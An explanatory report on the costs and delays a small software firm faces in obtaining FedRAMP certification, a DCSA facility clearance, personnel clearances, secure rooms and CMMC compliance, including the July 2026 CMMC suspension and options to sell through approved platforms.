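Even if Larkfield wins certification, the truck agency must still sign its own authorization to operate and then monitor its use of the service. Waterman told FedRAMP's board in December 2025 that most agencies had not updated their security policies as the law required. He blamed FedRAMP for not giving them a clear starting point and promised sample policies. Until an agency changes its practices, its security office may be unfamiliar with 20x packages and take just as long to review them.

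A sponsor gave a provider some assurance that one agency wanted the product. On the 20x route, Larkfield could pay an assessor, earn Class C certification and still find no buyer. This is presumably why FedRAMP tells newcomers to start at a lower class.

It is hard to tell how often that happens. FedRAMP says agencies already use pilot-certified products widely, but it has admitted it lacks the data to show this in the Marketplace. In July 2026 it also stopped publishing figures on how many agencies reuse each service.

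### Whether faster certification weakens scrutiny

Under 20x, FedRAMP certifies services without a prior review by a sponsor's security staff, and Class A applicants do not need a FedRAMP assessor either. FedRAMP has acknowledged SOC 2's limitations and promised "some initial guardrails" for services that rely on it.

FedRAMP conceded in November 2026 that 20x had "at times felt overwhelmingly fast", especially to people in government, but noted that the first Class A certification came more than 17 months after the announcement of 20x and more than two years after OMB's memorandum. That timeline is a fair defense of the pace of reform, but it is little evidence of how carefully FedRAMP reviews each service.

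The rules themselves are a better defense. Assessors must test whether safeguards work, and providers must keep measuring them after certification. FedRAMP also expects providers to mitigate serious internet-facing vulnerabilities within two to four days. According to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), some companies objected that they lacked the resources to fix flaws that quickly, and Waterman answered that such companies should not sell to the government. The deadline will keep out some small firms, but an unpatched flaw exposes an agency's data just as badly whatever the vendor's size.

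Class A services get the lightest review, and as long as agencies use them mainly for non-sensitive data, that review applies to the least sensitive work. FedRAMP says Class A may also be adequate for some more sensitive uses. An official who approves such a use can no longer assume that a sponsor has already studied the service.

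## Obtaining a facility clearance

Larkfield can now seek FedRAMP Certification without waiting for an agency, but its Air Force plan still depends on someone else starting the facility clearance process. DCSA doesn't charge companies for vetting. The main burdens on a newcomer are the time it takes and the salaries of the people who prepare for it.

### Finding a sponsor with classified work to share

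A sponsor must show DCSA that the company needs classified information for a particular piece of government work. A lot of defense work doesn't qualify. A contract may require background checks or passes to enter a base without giving anyone access to classified information, and DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021) warns that such requirements don't make a company eligible. Neither does handling sensitive unclassified data, which falls under a separate Defense Department scheme, Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

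To sponsor a company after awarding it a contract, an agency sends DCSA the statement of work and a form setting out the contract's security requirements. If the company is still bidding, the agency must also explain why the company needs access before the award. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide for employers on the job site ClearedJobs.Net, lists the five main reasons DCSA gave in 2022 for rejecting sponsorships. Two were that the request showed no obvious need for classified access and that the solicitation involved nothing classified before award. The other three were paperwork errors, such as a security form that contradicted the request.

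If Larkfield has no clearance, a prime contractor that wants to give it a classified subcontract must ask DCSA to begin the clearance process. That duty helps Larkfield only after the prime has picked it. If the prime knows a cleared company that can do the same job, it can avoid the paperwork and the wait by picking that company instead.

Larkfield would still need a clearance if it won the prime contract and passed the classified work to a cleared subcontractor. Under the rules in the eCFR, a prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will see classified information.

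A company cannot apply for its own clearance because the first condition for one depends on the government's needs. Larkfield can prove who owns it, but only the Air Force or one of its contractors can confirm that the work requires Larkfield to see aircraft data. Requiring a sponsor also limits how many companies DCSA has to vet, but a fee could do that instead. The rules already forbid companies from using a clearance in advertising, which gives them less reason to seek one just to impress customers.

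### When an uncleared company can bid

The rules are somewhat looser than small firms suggest when they complain that they need a contract to get a clearance and a clearance to get a contract. *Industrial Security as A Barrier to Non-Traditional Vendor Participation* (Astafan, Browning and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the "contract-sponsorship paradox".

If bidders don't need to see anything classified, an uncleared company can usually bid and win, though it must wait for its clearance before starting the classified work. If the bidding documents are themselves classified, Larkfield needs a clearance just to read them, and the deadline for bids may pass before DCSA finishes processing it.

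Some solicitations require bidders to hold a clearance already when they bid or when the agency makes the award. Larkfield could compete for these contracts only if someone had sponsored it earlier for different work.

Cleared firms have an advantage even in an open competition. Suppose the Air Force wants maintenance software running within six months, and Larkfield offers to supply it for $100,000 less than a cleared rival. The contracting officer doesn't know whether Larkfield could start in two months or ten. A cautious officer might reasonably pay more for the rival, and Larkfield would lose the contract even though no rule excluded it.

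A bidder that thinks a clearance requirement is too restrictive can file a protest with GAO, which decides disputes over federal contracts. The agency must then show that it reasonably needs the restriction. The winner needs a clearance before starting because the work is classified, but the agency needs another reason to require one from every bidder months earlier.

Joint ventures have had particular trouble with such requirements. Two companies that bid together often form a new company, which has no clearance even if both owners do. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the new company must be a separate legal entity, win a classified contract or find a sponsor, and appoint its own security officials.

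In 2021, GAO sustained a protest by InfoPoint against the Air Force's requirement that a joint venture hold a facility clearance itself. Congress had barred the Defense Department from requiring a separate clearance for a joint venture whose members all had one, and the Small Business Administration's rules also allowed the members' clearances to count. The decision makes it easier for cleared companies to work together, but it doesn't help a company like Larkfield that has no clearance to contribute.

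### The first 45 days

Larkfield should get a CAGE code, the identifier the government assigns to its suppliers, before anyone sponsors the company for a clearance. According to Jones, DCSA warns that starting without one can cause long delays or end the process. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email. The date of that email is day one for the deadlines, and weekends and holidays count toward them.

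By day 20, Larkfield must upload a package of documents that varies with its legal structure. The package includes its governing documents, a chart of its owners, a list of its key management personnel and a signed security agreement with the government. It also includes Standard Form 328, on which the company discloses foreign owners, contracts and other ties.

The company must fill three posts with people who can hold clearances. The senior management official has overall authority over the business, the facility security officer runs the security program, and the insider threat program senior official is responsible for detecting employees who might leak or steal information. The security officer and the insider threat official must be US citizens and employees of the company. One person may hold more than one post, so Larkfield's chief executive could be the senior management official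 and an operations manager could fill the other two posts. A large contractor can hire specialists for these jobs, but Larkfield's operations manager would have to do them on top of existing work.

DCSA decides which other owners, directors and officers need clearances. The company can exclude some of them instead, but only if DCSA allows it. To do so, its board must pass a resolution, in wording set by the regulations, that they will not have access to classified information.

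The managers who need clearances must submit long background questionnaires and their fingerprints by day 45. They can't do so until DCSA has reviewed the company's package and opened the forms for them, so Larkfield could be waiting for DCSA as the deadline approaches. Larkfield could also miss the fingerprint deadline by relying on the 2021 handbook, which allowed up to 14 more days. Jones found that DCSA's current instructions require fingerprints by day 45.

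After a company meets both deadlines and finishes its first round of paperwork, the background investigations come next. DCSA warns of "significant time impacts" if essential managers don't already hold clearances at the right level. Anyone who last held a clearance more than 24 months ago must start again with a new questionnaire, so founders with recent defense experience have an advantage. For the same reason, the engineer Larkfield hired from a Top Secret job might make a good security officer, although the chief executive would still need a clearance.

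A DCSA representative also visits for an orientation meeting about the company's security and insider threat programs. Companies in Larkfield's position therefore have to plan a security program before they know whether they will be allowed to use it.

### Interim, final and limited clearances

DCSA may grant an interim clearance before the full investigations are complete. Under the handbook, the company must have no unresolved foreign ownership, control or influence, its essential managers must hold at least interim clearances, and the orientation meeting must have taken place. Even then, DCSA has full discretion, so a company that promised an agency a start date based on an interim clearance would take a considerable risk.

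For a final clearance, every essential manager must be cleared at the final level, so one slow investigation can delay the company's clearance. In a firm with two essential managers, replacing the one whose case is slow may not be practical. The company must also have no pending changes, such as a new owner, that could affect DCSA's decision.

The rules also allow a limited clearance, which covers one narrowly defined contract and only the sponsoring agency's information. The agency must show a compelling need, explain the limit and formally accept the risk. A limited clearance might suit Larkfield's first Air Force project, but another agency couldn't rely on it, and DCSA would end it when the project no longer required access.

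A final clearance has no expiry date. If a company doesn't comply with the rules, DCSA can revoke its clearance or invalidate it. Invalidation bars the company from new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the contracting agency agrees. Jones reports 24 invalidations and no revocations in fiscal year 2025, so cleared companies rarely lose eligibility for new classified contracts this way.

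### Foreign investors and board vetoes

Venture capital can complicate a clearance more than anything in Larkfield's own management. For example, the company might sell 15 percent of its shares to a foreign fund and also give the fund a board seat and a veto over the annual budget.

*Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025), a briefing by a DCSA official, gives the legal test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has direct or indirect power over its management or operations that may lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm classified contracts. The power counts "whether or not exercised", so a company could still meet the test even if a foreign fund promised never to use its veto.

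DCSA then weighs how serious the influence is. It considers whether a foreign government owns part of the company, what agreements the United States has with the countries involved, how sensitive the information is, and any record of espionage or illegal technology transfer. A small stake held by a pension fund in an allied country is therefore much less serious than a controlling stake held by a hostile government, though Larkfield would have to disclose both.

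An American fund can also cause delay. Larkfield's ownership chart must trace each owner up to whoever ultimately controls it, and the fund may have foreign backers whose names it has promised to keep confidential. According to Jones, a domestic investor with a board veto may also count as key management personnel, even if it takes no part in running the business. DCSA must then decide whether to clear or exclude the investor.

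Once DCSA finds that a company is under foreign influence, the eCFR requires DCSA to treat the company as ineligible until protective measures are in place. The company can't get an interim clearance in the meantime. A rival with only domestic owners could get one and begin work while Larkfield was still negotiating.

What the company must do depends on how much power the foreign investor has:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual measure | Main effect |
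|---|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to appoint a director | Board resolution | The company formally shuts the investor out of classified information |
| Board seat, but no effective control | Security control agreement | A cleared outside director joins the board, and a board committee oversees security |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | Similar but stricter, with possible limits on access to the most restricted information |
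| Effective ownership or control, where the company needs fuller access | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens take over the owner's voting rights |

A large defense contractor can spread the cost of an outside director and a security committee over many contracts. For a 20-person firm with one possible classified project, it may be cheaper to persuade the fund to give up its board seat and veto. But the fund asked for those rights to protect its money, so it may want a larger stake or a lower share price in return. A startup that expects to seek defense work would do better to discuss these rights before it signs the investment agreement.

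After it is cleared, a company must still report significant changes in its foreign ties within 30 days. At a March 2026 meeting recorded by the Information Security Oversight Office (2026), which oversees the classified contracting program, an industry representative asked for more time to collect the details. The deadline is hardest on startups, which take on new investors far more often than established contractors do.

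Foreign ownership reviews are also spreading beyond classified work. Kitzman described a Defense Department instruction that covers contracts, subcontracts and research awards worth more than $5 million but exempts commercial contracts. Larkfield might be exempt if it sold a standard commercial product, but a startup building something specially for the military might face a review even if it handles no classified information.

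### How many companies get through

DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 clearance packages a year and returns 67 percent of them because something is missing or incomplete. Jones takes these figures from DCSA's December 2025 newsletter, which named three common faults:

- Companies send a chart of their staff when DCSA wants a chart of the companies and people that own them.
- They give vague answers on the foreign interests form, especially about foreign contracts.
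- Their lists of key managers contradict their governing documents.

A company whose package is returned can correct it and resubmit. The figure shows that most companies fail on a given attempt because of paperwork, but not how many give up. A company with an experienced security officer would be less likely to make these mistakes, so the burden probably falls more heavily on newcomers. This is unproven because DCSA's figure doesn't separate the two groups.

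An earlier DCSA memorandum, effective in March 2023, gave more detailed figures. Packages for new or upgraded clearances went through the process 2.5 times on average, and DCSA rejected 70 percent of them. Sponsors' requests took 1.93 attempts on average, with a 53 percent rejection rate. DCSA's target was 1.1 attempts and a 15 percent rejection rate. The 67 percent figure from 2025 is not necessarily an improvement because, as Jones points out, it combines types of package that the memorandum counted separately.

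Since that memorandum, DCSA has removed a request from the queue if the sponsor resubmits it with the same faults. If the company resubmits its own package with the same faults, DCSA stops the process, but the sponsorship remains in place.

The queue has been getting shorter. Jones, citing DCSA's budget request for fiscal year 2027, reports that 247 cases were pending in fiscal year 2025, down from 307 and 482 in earlier counts. DCSA issued 1,132 clearances that year, but comparisons with previous years are unreliable because two older budget documents give the same total, 831, for different years.

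None of these figures shows how long a clearance takes. DCSA publishes no average and says it is "unable to provide a timeline" because there are too many variables. Jones rightly rejects estimates like the one you get by dividing the 247 pending cases by the 1,132 clearances issued, which gives 0.22 years, or about 80 days. That method works only if cases arrive and leave at a steady rate and both figures cover the same stages of the process. But the queue was shrinking, and it is unclear whether a package counts as pending while the company is correcting it.

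The lack of an average wait time is a problem for newcomers, which have to tell customers and investors when they can start, but not for established contractors that already have a clearance. If Larkfield expected $250,000 a year in profit from the Air Force program, it would have to decide whether to bid without knowing if the wait would cost it four months' profit, about $83,000, or the full $250,000.

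Events outside the company can lengthen the wait. During the 2025 government shutdown, DCSA's *Voice of Industry* (2025) announced on October 31 that the agency would begin processing clearances for companies supporting activities exempt from the shutdown. Newcomers without such work had no similar assurance.

### What companies told the Naval Postgraduate School

There is no official data on the companies that struggle or drop out, so the interviews by Astafan and colleagues are useful evidence of what goes wrong. For a graduate project at the Naval Postgraduate School, the four military officers interviewed government security experts and companies, looked for recurring complaints, and mapped the process as a first-time applicant would experience it.

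They found that companies struggled with a convoluted process, scattered information, outdated policy and unfamiliar government jargon. The expense also pushed small businesses to work under a prime contractor and use its clearance and facilities. This lets small firms enter the market, but they argue that it discourages independent innovation and leaves the firms reliant on the prime.

Their best-known proposal to fix the paperwork is "TurboFCL", software that would guide applicants through simple questions, fill in repeated information automatically and show the status of the case. It seems well suited to the faults DCSA later reported, since it could flag a manager who appears in the governing documents but not on the list of key personnel. It would not help a company without a sponsor. They also recommended more staff and money for DCSA, wider use of interim clearances, financial help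 for applicants and a way to appeal.

The study can't establish how common these problems are, because it recruited participants through what it called a "trusted network" rather than by random sampling. It lists eight private companies, including the large defense firms Anduril and Collins Aerospace, and the companies interviewed ranged from five to 80,000 employees. An official at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, sponsored the topic after hearing small businesses complain. The complaints aren't false for that reason, but the study was likely to find obstacles because it set out to look for them.

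### DCSA's new targets

DCSA (2026) set much faster targets in its June 2026 strategic plan. In 90 percent of cases, it aims to finish vetting a company, including for foreign influence, within 14 calendar days of receiving the company's package, and within 30 days in the rest. If a company needs protective measures against foreign influence, DCSA wants them in place within an average of 45 days from the choice of contractor or the decision on risk.

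These are goals for the future, and even meeting them might not give Larkfield a clearance in two weeks. If Larkfield submitted its package on day 20 and DCSA took 14 days to review it, the review would end on day 34. Larkfield's managers would still have until day 45 to submit their background questionnaires, and the investigations would follow. The target therefore appears to cover only DCSA's review of the company, not the whole wait. It also leaves out the search for a sponsor, and the plan doesn't explain how DCSA will count packages it returns for correction.

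Much depends on a new data system called NI2, which is supposed to replace several older ones and help DCSA sort cases by risk. The June plan calls for it to be fully in use by September 2027, the end of the fiscal year. But GAO had reported two months earlier that the part handling facility clearances wasn't due until fiscal year 2028, according to Jones, and put the system's planned cost at about $163 million. DCSA may have sped up the work since then, but the plan gives no reason for the earlier date.

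### A contract designed to come with a clearance

The Defense Innovation Unit has proposed addressing the shortage of sponsors more directly by sponsoring startups itself. Vincent (2026) reported the plan on September 10 in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*. At the time, officials expected to invite applications within a few weeks.

A company with technology in a chosen field would apply for a low-cost prototype contract and provide something modest in return, such as a product roadmap. The unit would then take the company through the clearance process and, if DCSA approved, keep the clearance active for a fixed period of more than a year. The company could then join classified discussions about what the military needs before competing for a larger contract.

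This would break the circle without changing the rule on sponsors, because the small contract itself would create the need for classified access. Sarah Pearson, who leads the effort, said she wanted nearly yes-or-no decisions on applicants and the same period for every company that met the criteria. That is fairer to an unknown newcomer than letting each program office decide whom to help. But the unit still chooses the technology, so Larkfield could not use this route if the first invitation were for drones or satellites, for example.

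DCSA has also begun processing clearances for some venture-backed startups under what it calls a rapid model. The agency uses AI to sort and review cases, and works on the requirements for the company, its staff and its premises at the same time rather than one after another. Blake Moore, DCSA's chief operating officer, said this had cut the time to clear these companies by a factor of five or six.

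Moore's figure is a reported result, unlike the targets in the June plan, but he didn't give a starting point or say how many companies it covers. A sixfold cut could mean going from 12 months to two, or from six months to one. Ordinary applicants also can't assume the same speed, because DCSA designed the model for startups that the Pentagon considers critical, and their cases may move quickly partly because they get more attention.

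A startup cleared this way would still have to find lasting classified work. If Larkfield won no other classified contract before its prototype contract ran out, it could lose its clearance and have to look for a sponsor again.

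## Secure rooms, cleared staff and cybersecurity approvals for defense work

When Larkfield receives its facility clearance, its chief executive and operations manager are cleared, but its engineers still can't see the aircraft data. The company also has nowhere to keep the data and no computers approved to process it. Larkfield should start with the engineers' clearances, which take more than six months on average, and look for a secure room while it waits. It should seek approval for its computers last, because officials approve a classified system for use in a particular place.

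If a contract calls for CMMC, the Defense Department's scheme for protecting sensitive unclassified data, the company must have the required status even earlier, before the department awards the contract.

### Waiting for cleared engineers

Larkfield can put its engineers forward once it has its own clearance. In September 2026, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, relayed DCSA's latest average waits for contractors' employees seeking a first clearance:

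| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

During adjudication, officials weigh the investigators' findings and make a decision. This takes longer than the investigation at both levels, so hiring more investigators would not shorten most of the wait.

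DCSA now reports the average wait for all cases, but its older figures often covered only the fastest 90 percent, which makes them a poor comparison. If nine applicants wait 100 days each and a tenth waits 600, the average is 100 days for the fastest 90 percent and 150 days for all ten. ClearanceJobs also says that waits are getting longer, and demand for first-time investigations has risen since February, but the new method makes it hard to tell how much longer waits have become.

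If an engineer costs Larkfield $150,000 a year, the company will spend about $81,000 on her during an average wait for a Secret clearance. She can work on the truck software in the meantime, so that money isn't wasted. A startup whose only product is classified has no unclassified work to give her while she waits.

Larkfield could instead hire people who already hold clearances, as large contractors do when they move staff from one program to another. But the government now runs continuous checks on about 984,000 contractor employees, and an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract. Industry representatives complained to DCSA that they had no reliable timeline for resolving these alerts. A large contractor can send someone else, but Larkfield may have only one engineer who knows the relevant code.

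### Storing secrets and building a SCIF

Larkfield can avoid storing Secret data by sending its engineers to work at a government site or a prime contractor's. To get DCSA's approval to keep a few documents or drives at its own office, it will usually need an approved safe and strict control over who can open it. If Larkfield leaves Secret material out overnight, the whole room must meet tougher standards for its walls, locks and alarms.

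A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room with stricter requirements, used for intelligence that needs extra protection because it could reveal how the government obtained it. A company needs a government sponsor for the room as well as for its facility clearance, and it must get its security plan approved before construction starts.

CongressDocket's *To accelerate accreditation and access to sensitive compartmented information facilities for industry* summarizes a proposal to speed up a slow part of accrediting secure rooms, in which officials review the construction plan and then the technical drawings at 30, 60 and 90 percent completion. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would plan how to run the reviews, construction and computer installation in parallel, reuse standard designs and let trained military personnel review the plans.

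When one agency accredits a secure room, a second agency must still agree to use it. Larkfield could rent a desk in a commercial SCIF and then learn that its Air Force customer won't accept the room. Two companies on different programs generally can't work there side by side, because each could overhear the other's secrets. Under the proposal, the department's plan would also have to propose designating shared commercial facilities as valid workplaces for every type of classified work the department authorizes. If the department adopted that idea, customers would no longer reject a room because another agency had accredited it, but companies on different programs still generally couldn't work there side by side.

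The compromise defense policy bill for fiscal year 2026 included a measure to speed up industry's access to SCIFs, according to DefenseScoop's *House Defense Modernization Caucus touts key reforms it helped secure*. The bill became law in December 2025. The proposal that CongressDocket summarizes calls only for a plan within 180 days, so under it companies would get no new rooms until the department acted on the plan.

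Prices vary widely with the size of the room and the state of the building. Suppose a small SCIF costs Larkfield $500,000, and the company hopes to earn a profit of $250,000 a year from the Air Force. Larkfield would need two years to recover the cost. If the program ended after one year, it would own an expensive office that private customers don't need.

The Pentagon has begun to offer an alternative to fixed secure facilities. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*, reported that on September 3 the department launched the Secure Space Network, a plan for about 50 mobile SCIFs with their own information systems. It could send them to military bases, industrial sites or wherever else companies need them. The department's Office of Industrial Base Growth will run the project, and officials said they might build more if demand grows. They described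 the time and money needed for a fixed facility as a barrier to entry for new suppliers.

The planned network would let companies share a large fixed cost, which suits a firm with one classified project. But it would have only 50 rooms, and DCSA cleared 1,132 companies in fiscal year 2025 alone, or about 23 per room. Most of them may never need a SCIF, though contractors cleared in earlier years will want the rooms too. How much the network helps newcomers will depend largely on whether the Pentagon reserves time for them.

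### Approval for a network

A software company usually needs a computer in its secure room. The approvals Larkfield needs depend on whether it puts classified data on its own machines or sells the Air Force a cloud service that holds the data.

DCSA must authorize a classified system in Larkfield's own office before anyone puts secret data on it. Connecting the system to SIPRNet, the department's Secret network, needs further approval and a government customer who requires the connection. The SCIF proposal also calls on the department to review its policies on mobile SIPRNet equipment in contractors' facilities, which could spare some companies a permanent installation.

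For cloud services, the Defense Department sorts data into impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, having merged Levels 1 and 3 into adjacent levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which laws, regulations or government policy require or allow agencies to protect. A technical drawing of a weapon part is a typical example.

| Impact level | Data | What the department adds to FedRAMP |
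|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and less sensitive unclassified information | Very little beyond a moderate authorization |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Extra defense safeguards and a connection through a gateway that the department controls |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Stricter safeguards, separation from nonfederal customers and limits on who may run the service |
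| 6 | Information up to Secret | A separate cloud on the classified network, with cleared staff and cleared premises |

Larkfield's truck software, certified by FedRAMP at Class C, would already be close to Level 2. The aircraft version belongs at Level 6, where FedRAMP Certification helps much less. Larkfield would have to run a second copy of its product on a separate network, maintained by cleared staff, and release every update twice.

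The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's shared networks, reviews the service and grants a provisional authorization. The Air Force's authorizing official must then sign an authorization to operate, as at a civilian agency. A provider normally needs a defense customer to sponsor its request for the provisional authorization. A company that used 20x to avoid finding a sponsor therefore still needs one to handle sensitive defense data. It should also ask early whether the department will accept its 20x evidence, because officials wrote the impact levels around FedRAMP's older baselines.

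The 2026 defense policy bill included a measure to speed up authorizations to operate. Faster authorization would help Larkfield but would not remove the cost of the second copy.

### What CMMC checks

CMMC applies to a contractor's own systems, including the ordinary office network on which Larkfield's staff read email about the contract. The Defense Department created the program in 2020 after its Inspector General found that contractors were not consistently following the existing rules, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Companies had been promising to protect sensitive data, and hardly anyone was checking. CMMC has three levels:

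| Level | Information | Requirements | Check under the original plan | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment or outside assessment every three years | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 110, plus 24 more | Government assessment every three years | On hold |

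Federal contract information is routine contract material, such as delivery schedules, that the government doesn't intend to publish. If Larkfield handled nothing more sensitive, it could assess itself against 15 basic requirements. If the Air Force sent it controlled drawings, it would need Level 2. Under the original plan, a company with defense-related controlled information had to hire an outside firm to assess it at Level 2.

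### What CMMC costs a small firm

The Defense Department estimates that an assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. For a small firm at Level 2, the department estimates about $34,277 for a self-assessment and about $101,752 for an outside assessment, according to SSE (2026), a technology vendor. Neither figure includes repairs, upgrades or staff time.

The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated the total cost of compliance at up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. At the profit assumed earlier, Larkfield would need more than two years to earn back the higher amount.

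Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) points out that contractors with controlled information have had to meet CMMC's underlying requirements since 2017, and that CMMC only added a check. The total cost with an outside assessor is about $67,000 higher than with self-assessment on the department's figures, and $205,000 higher on SBA's. These differences are only a rough measure of what the check costs, since firms that need an outside assessment may also have more to fix. Still, about two-thirds of SBA's higher total would remain without the outside assessment.

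A newcomer has to pay now for all of the security work, most of which an established contractor should have paid for years ago. SBA's totals are therefore a fair guide to the barrier Larkfield faces, but not a good guide to how much Larkfield would save if the government dropped outside assessments.

The Pentagon's free Project Spectrum program gives small and medium-sized companies training, tools and advice on their documents, and 21,535 companies were taking part in July 2025. The National Security Agency also gives contractors free threat intelligence and helps them find weaknesses in their networks. Larkfield could spend less on consultants by using these services, but it would still have to pay for new equipment and for someone to run it.

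### The July 2026 suspension

CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025, starting with self-assessments. Phase II, due a year later, would have made outside assessments a condition of winning many Level 2 contracts. On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase II and all later milestones. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) justified the suspension by saying that prohibitive costs were driving innovative companies out of defense work.

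The suspension changed how the department checks companies but not their duty to protect its data. Contractors must still meet the same 110 requirements for controlled information, and the department still carries out some assessments itself. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a second memorandum, issued the same day, which told contracting officers how to handle open solicitations and existing contracts. A company partway through a bid should therefore check whether the solicitation has been amended before paying an assessor.

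A task force had 60 days to recommend what should come next. On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. As of early December 2026, the July suspension is the only reform known to have taken effect. The Department of War's *About CMMC* placed the phase-in at Phase 1 after the announcement, with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and it remains there.

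### The dispute over outside assessments

Supporters of the suspension argue that Phase II could not have worked on schedule. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that future phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. The SBA warned that more than 120,000 small businesses would have had to seek compliance when only about 100 approved assessors were available.

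Those 100 assessors are firms. GAO counted 92 of them in December 2025, along with 633 certified individual assessors. If all 120,000 businesses needed an outside assessment every three years, each individual would have to do more than 60 a year, even if every assessor worked alone. The load would have been lighter, because some companies could assess themselves and the requirement applied only as contracts came up. But the shortage was a serious risk, and GAO found in March that the department had not worked out how to deal with it. Small firms would probably have suffered most, since a large contractor can book an assessor early and pay more for a convenient date.

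*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) also quotes Davies as saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security" and reports that she wants continuous checks instead of assessments at a single point in time. She also says that CMMC does not cover the machines on a factory floor, which an attacker could stop without stealing any data. Both criticisms are reasonable, and FedRAMP's 20x route responds to a similar complaint about paperwork. But a self-assessment every three years is also a check at a single point in time, and the company carries it out itself. Until the department adopts something better, the suspension leaves it with less evidence about companies' security.

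The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said over half favored the pause and some reform. The responses are evidence that the rules are unpopular with contractors, who would have paid for the assessments. They can't show how many data breaches the assessments would have prevented.

Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC at the Pentagon, makes the opposing case in Nextgov's *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). She argues that contractors' unverified promises had already failed, and that hostile governments and ransomware gangs are now faster and better funded than five years ago. She would keep the standard and help small firms meet it with loans for security improvements, which the government would back because most lenders don't know how to judge them. A loan would let Larkfield spread its costs over the years in which it hoped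 to earn the money back, though it wouldn't lower them.

Arrington has an obvious interest in defending her program, but some independent evidence supports her view of self-assessment. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported in August that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. Inflated scores are also unfair to careful newcomers. If Larkfield spends $388,600 to meet all 110 requirements and a rival meets half of them and claims the rest, the rival can offer a lower price. Outside assessments are expensive for small firms, but they protect honest ones from being undercut by rivals that inflate their scores.

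The two sides agree that officials label controlled information inconsistently. Arrington says two subcontractors doing nearly identical work can face different assessments as a result. She suggests using AI to sort the information first, with a contracting official making the final decision. Davies's office has heard the same complaint from industry and received recommendations that include clearer guidance and stricter marking by government program offices.

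Arrington says some companies now handle sensitive data under requirements that are too light, and better labeling would raise their costs. But it could save a small firm with no truly sensitive data more than the suspension does. By SBA's figures, the suspension saves such a firm perhaps $205,000 by dropping the outside assessment. A correct label would move the firm down to Level 1 and save most of the other $388,600 as well.

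## Comparing the cost of seeking approval with the cost of selling through an approved company

Instead of obtaining every approval itself, Larkfield could run its software on another company's certified platform, sell through a large cloud provider or a reseller, or work under a cleared prime contractor. Each option replaces part of the cost of approval with a fee and makes Larkfield dependent on another company. The options also differ in what they cover, since a reseller, for example, can give Larkfield a contract to sell under but no security approval.

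### What a company pays for its own approval

Knox Systems' *What Does FedRAMP Actually Cost?* (2026) breaks down the price of a Rev5 approval at the moderate level. Outside invoices total $430,000 to $1.7 million, engineers taken off product work cost another $300,000 to $800,000, and fixing problems can add $500,000. The total is roughly $730,000 to $3 million before the first sale. Knox hosts other companies' software for federal customers, so a high figure helps its sales, but its range falls within the one GAO collected from providers.

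Knox estimates yearly upkeep at $100,000 to $400,000, which looks too low given its own figures. The annual assessment and security tools alone cost $155,000 to $325,000, and Knox says one or two dedicated employees can add $200,000 to $400,000. Together these cost $355,000 to $725,000 a year.

The 20x route should be cheaper than Rev5. Platform28, a software vendor, estimates that 20x costs $145,000 to $360,000, compared with $500,000 to more than $2 million for Rev5. Few companies have tested that estimate. Carbone notes in *FedRAMP Certification Cost in 2026* that only 41 of the 564 services certified as of November 27, 2026 had used 20x.

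Larkfield could hire a consultant. Carbone's firm, Agency Cybersecurity, charges companies with up to 100 employees from $5,000 a month, plus a separately quoted amount for FedRAMP, and from $15,000 a month for a full-time engineer. But a consultant can't apply on Larkfield's behalf, and Larkfield stays accountable for everything in the package. In return, Larkfield holds the certification in its own name and doesn't owe anyone a share of its sales.

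### Running the software on an approved platform

A hosting platform such as Second Front's Game Warden has its own FedRAMP Certification, which covers the infrastructure and its monitoring. Larkfield would install its software there and inherit the platform's safeguards. It would remain responsible for its code, its rules on who can log in, and its handling of data, and an assessor would check only those parts, according to Second Front.

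Knox says its customers inherit 60 to 80 percent of the required safeguards. Carbone counts 322 required safeguards for Class C on the Rev5 route, so Larkfield would have about 65 to 130 left to implement itself.

Second Front's *2F Game Warden for FedRAMP Solution Brief* (2026) offers three versions of this service:

- **Inherit:** the customer relies on Game Warden's certification and needs no sponsor.
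- **Own:** the customer uses the platform to earn a certification and a Marketplace listing of its own. The brief says this needs a sponsor, but it dates from March, before 20x applications opened.
- **Prove:** the customer shows that it meets equivalent security requirements, without a formal government review.

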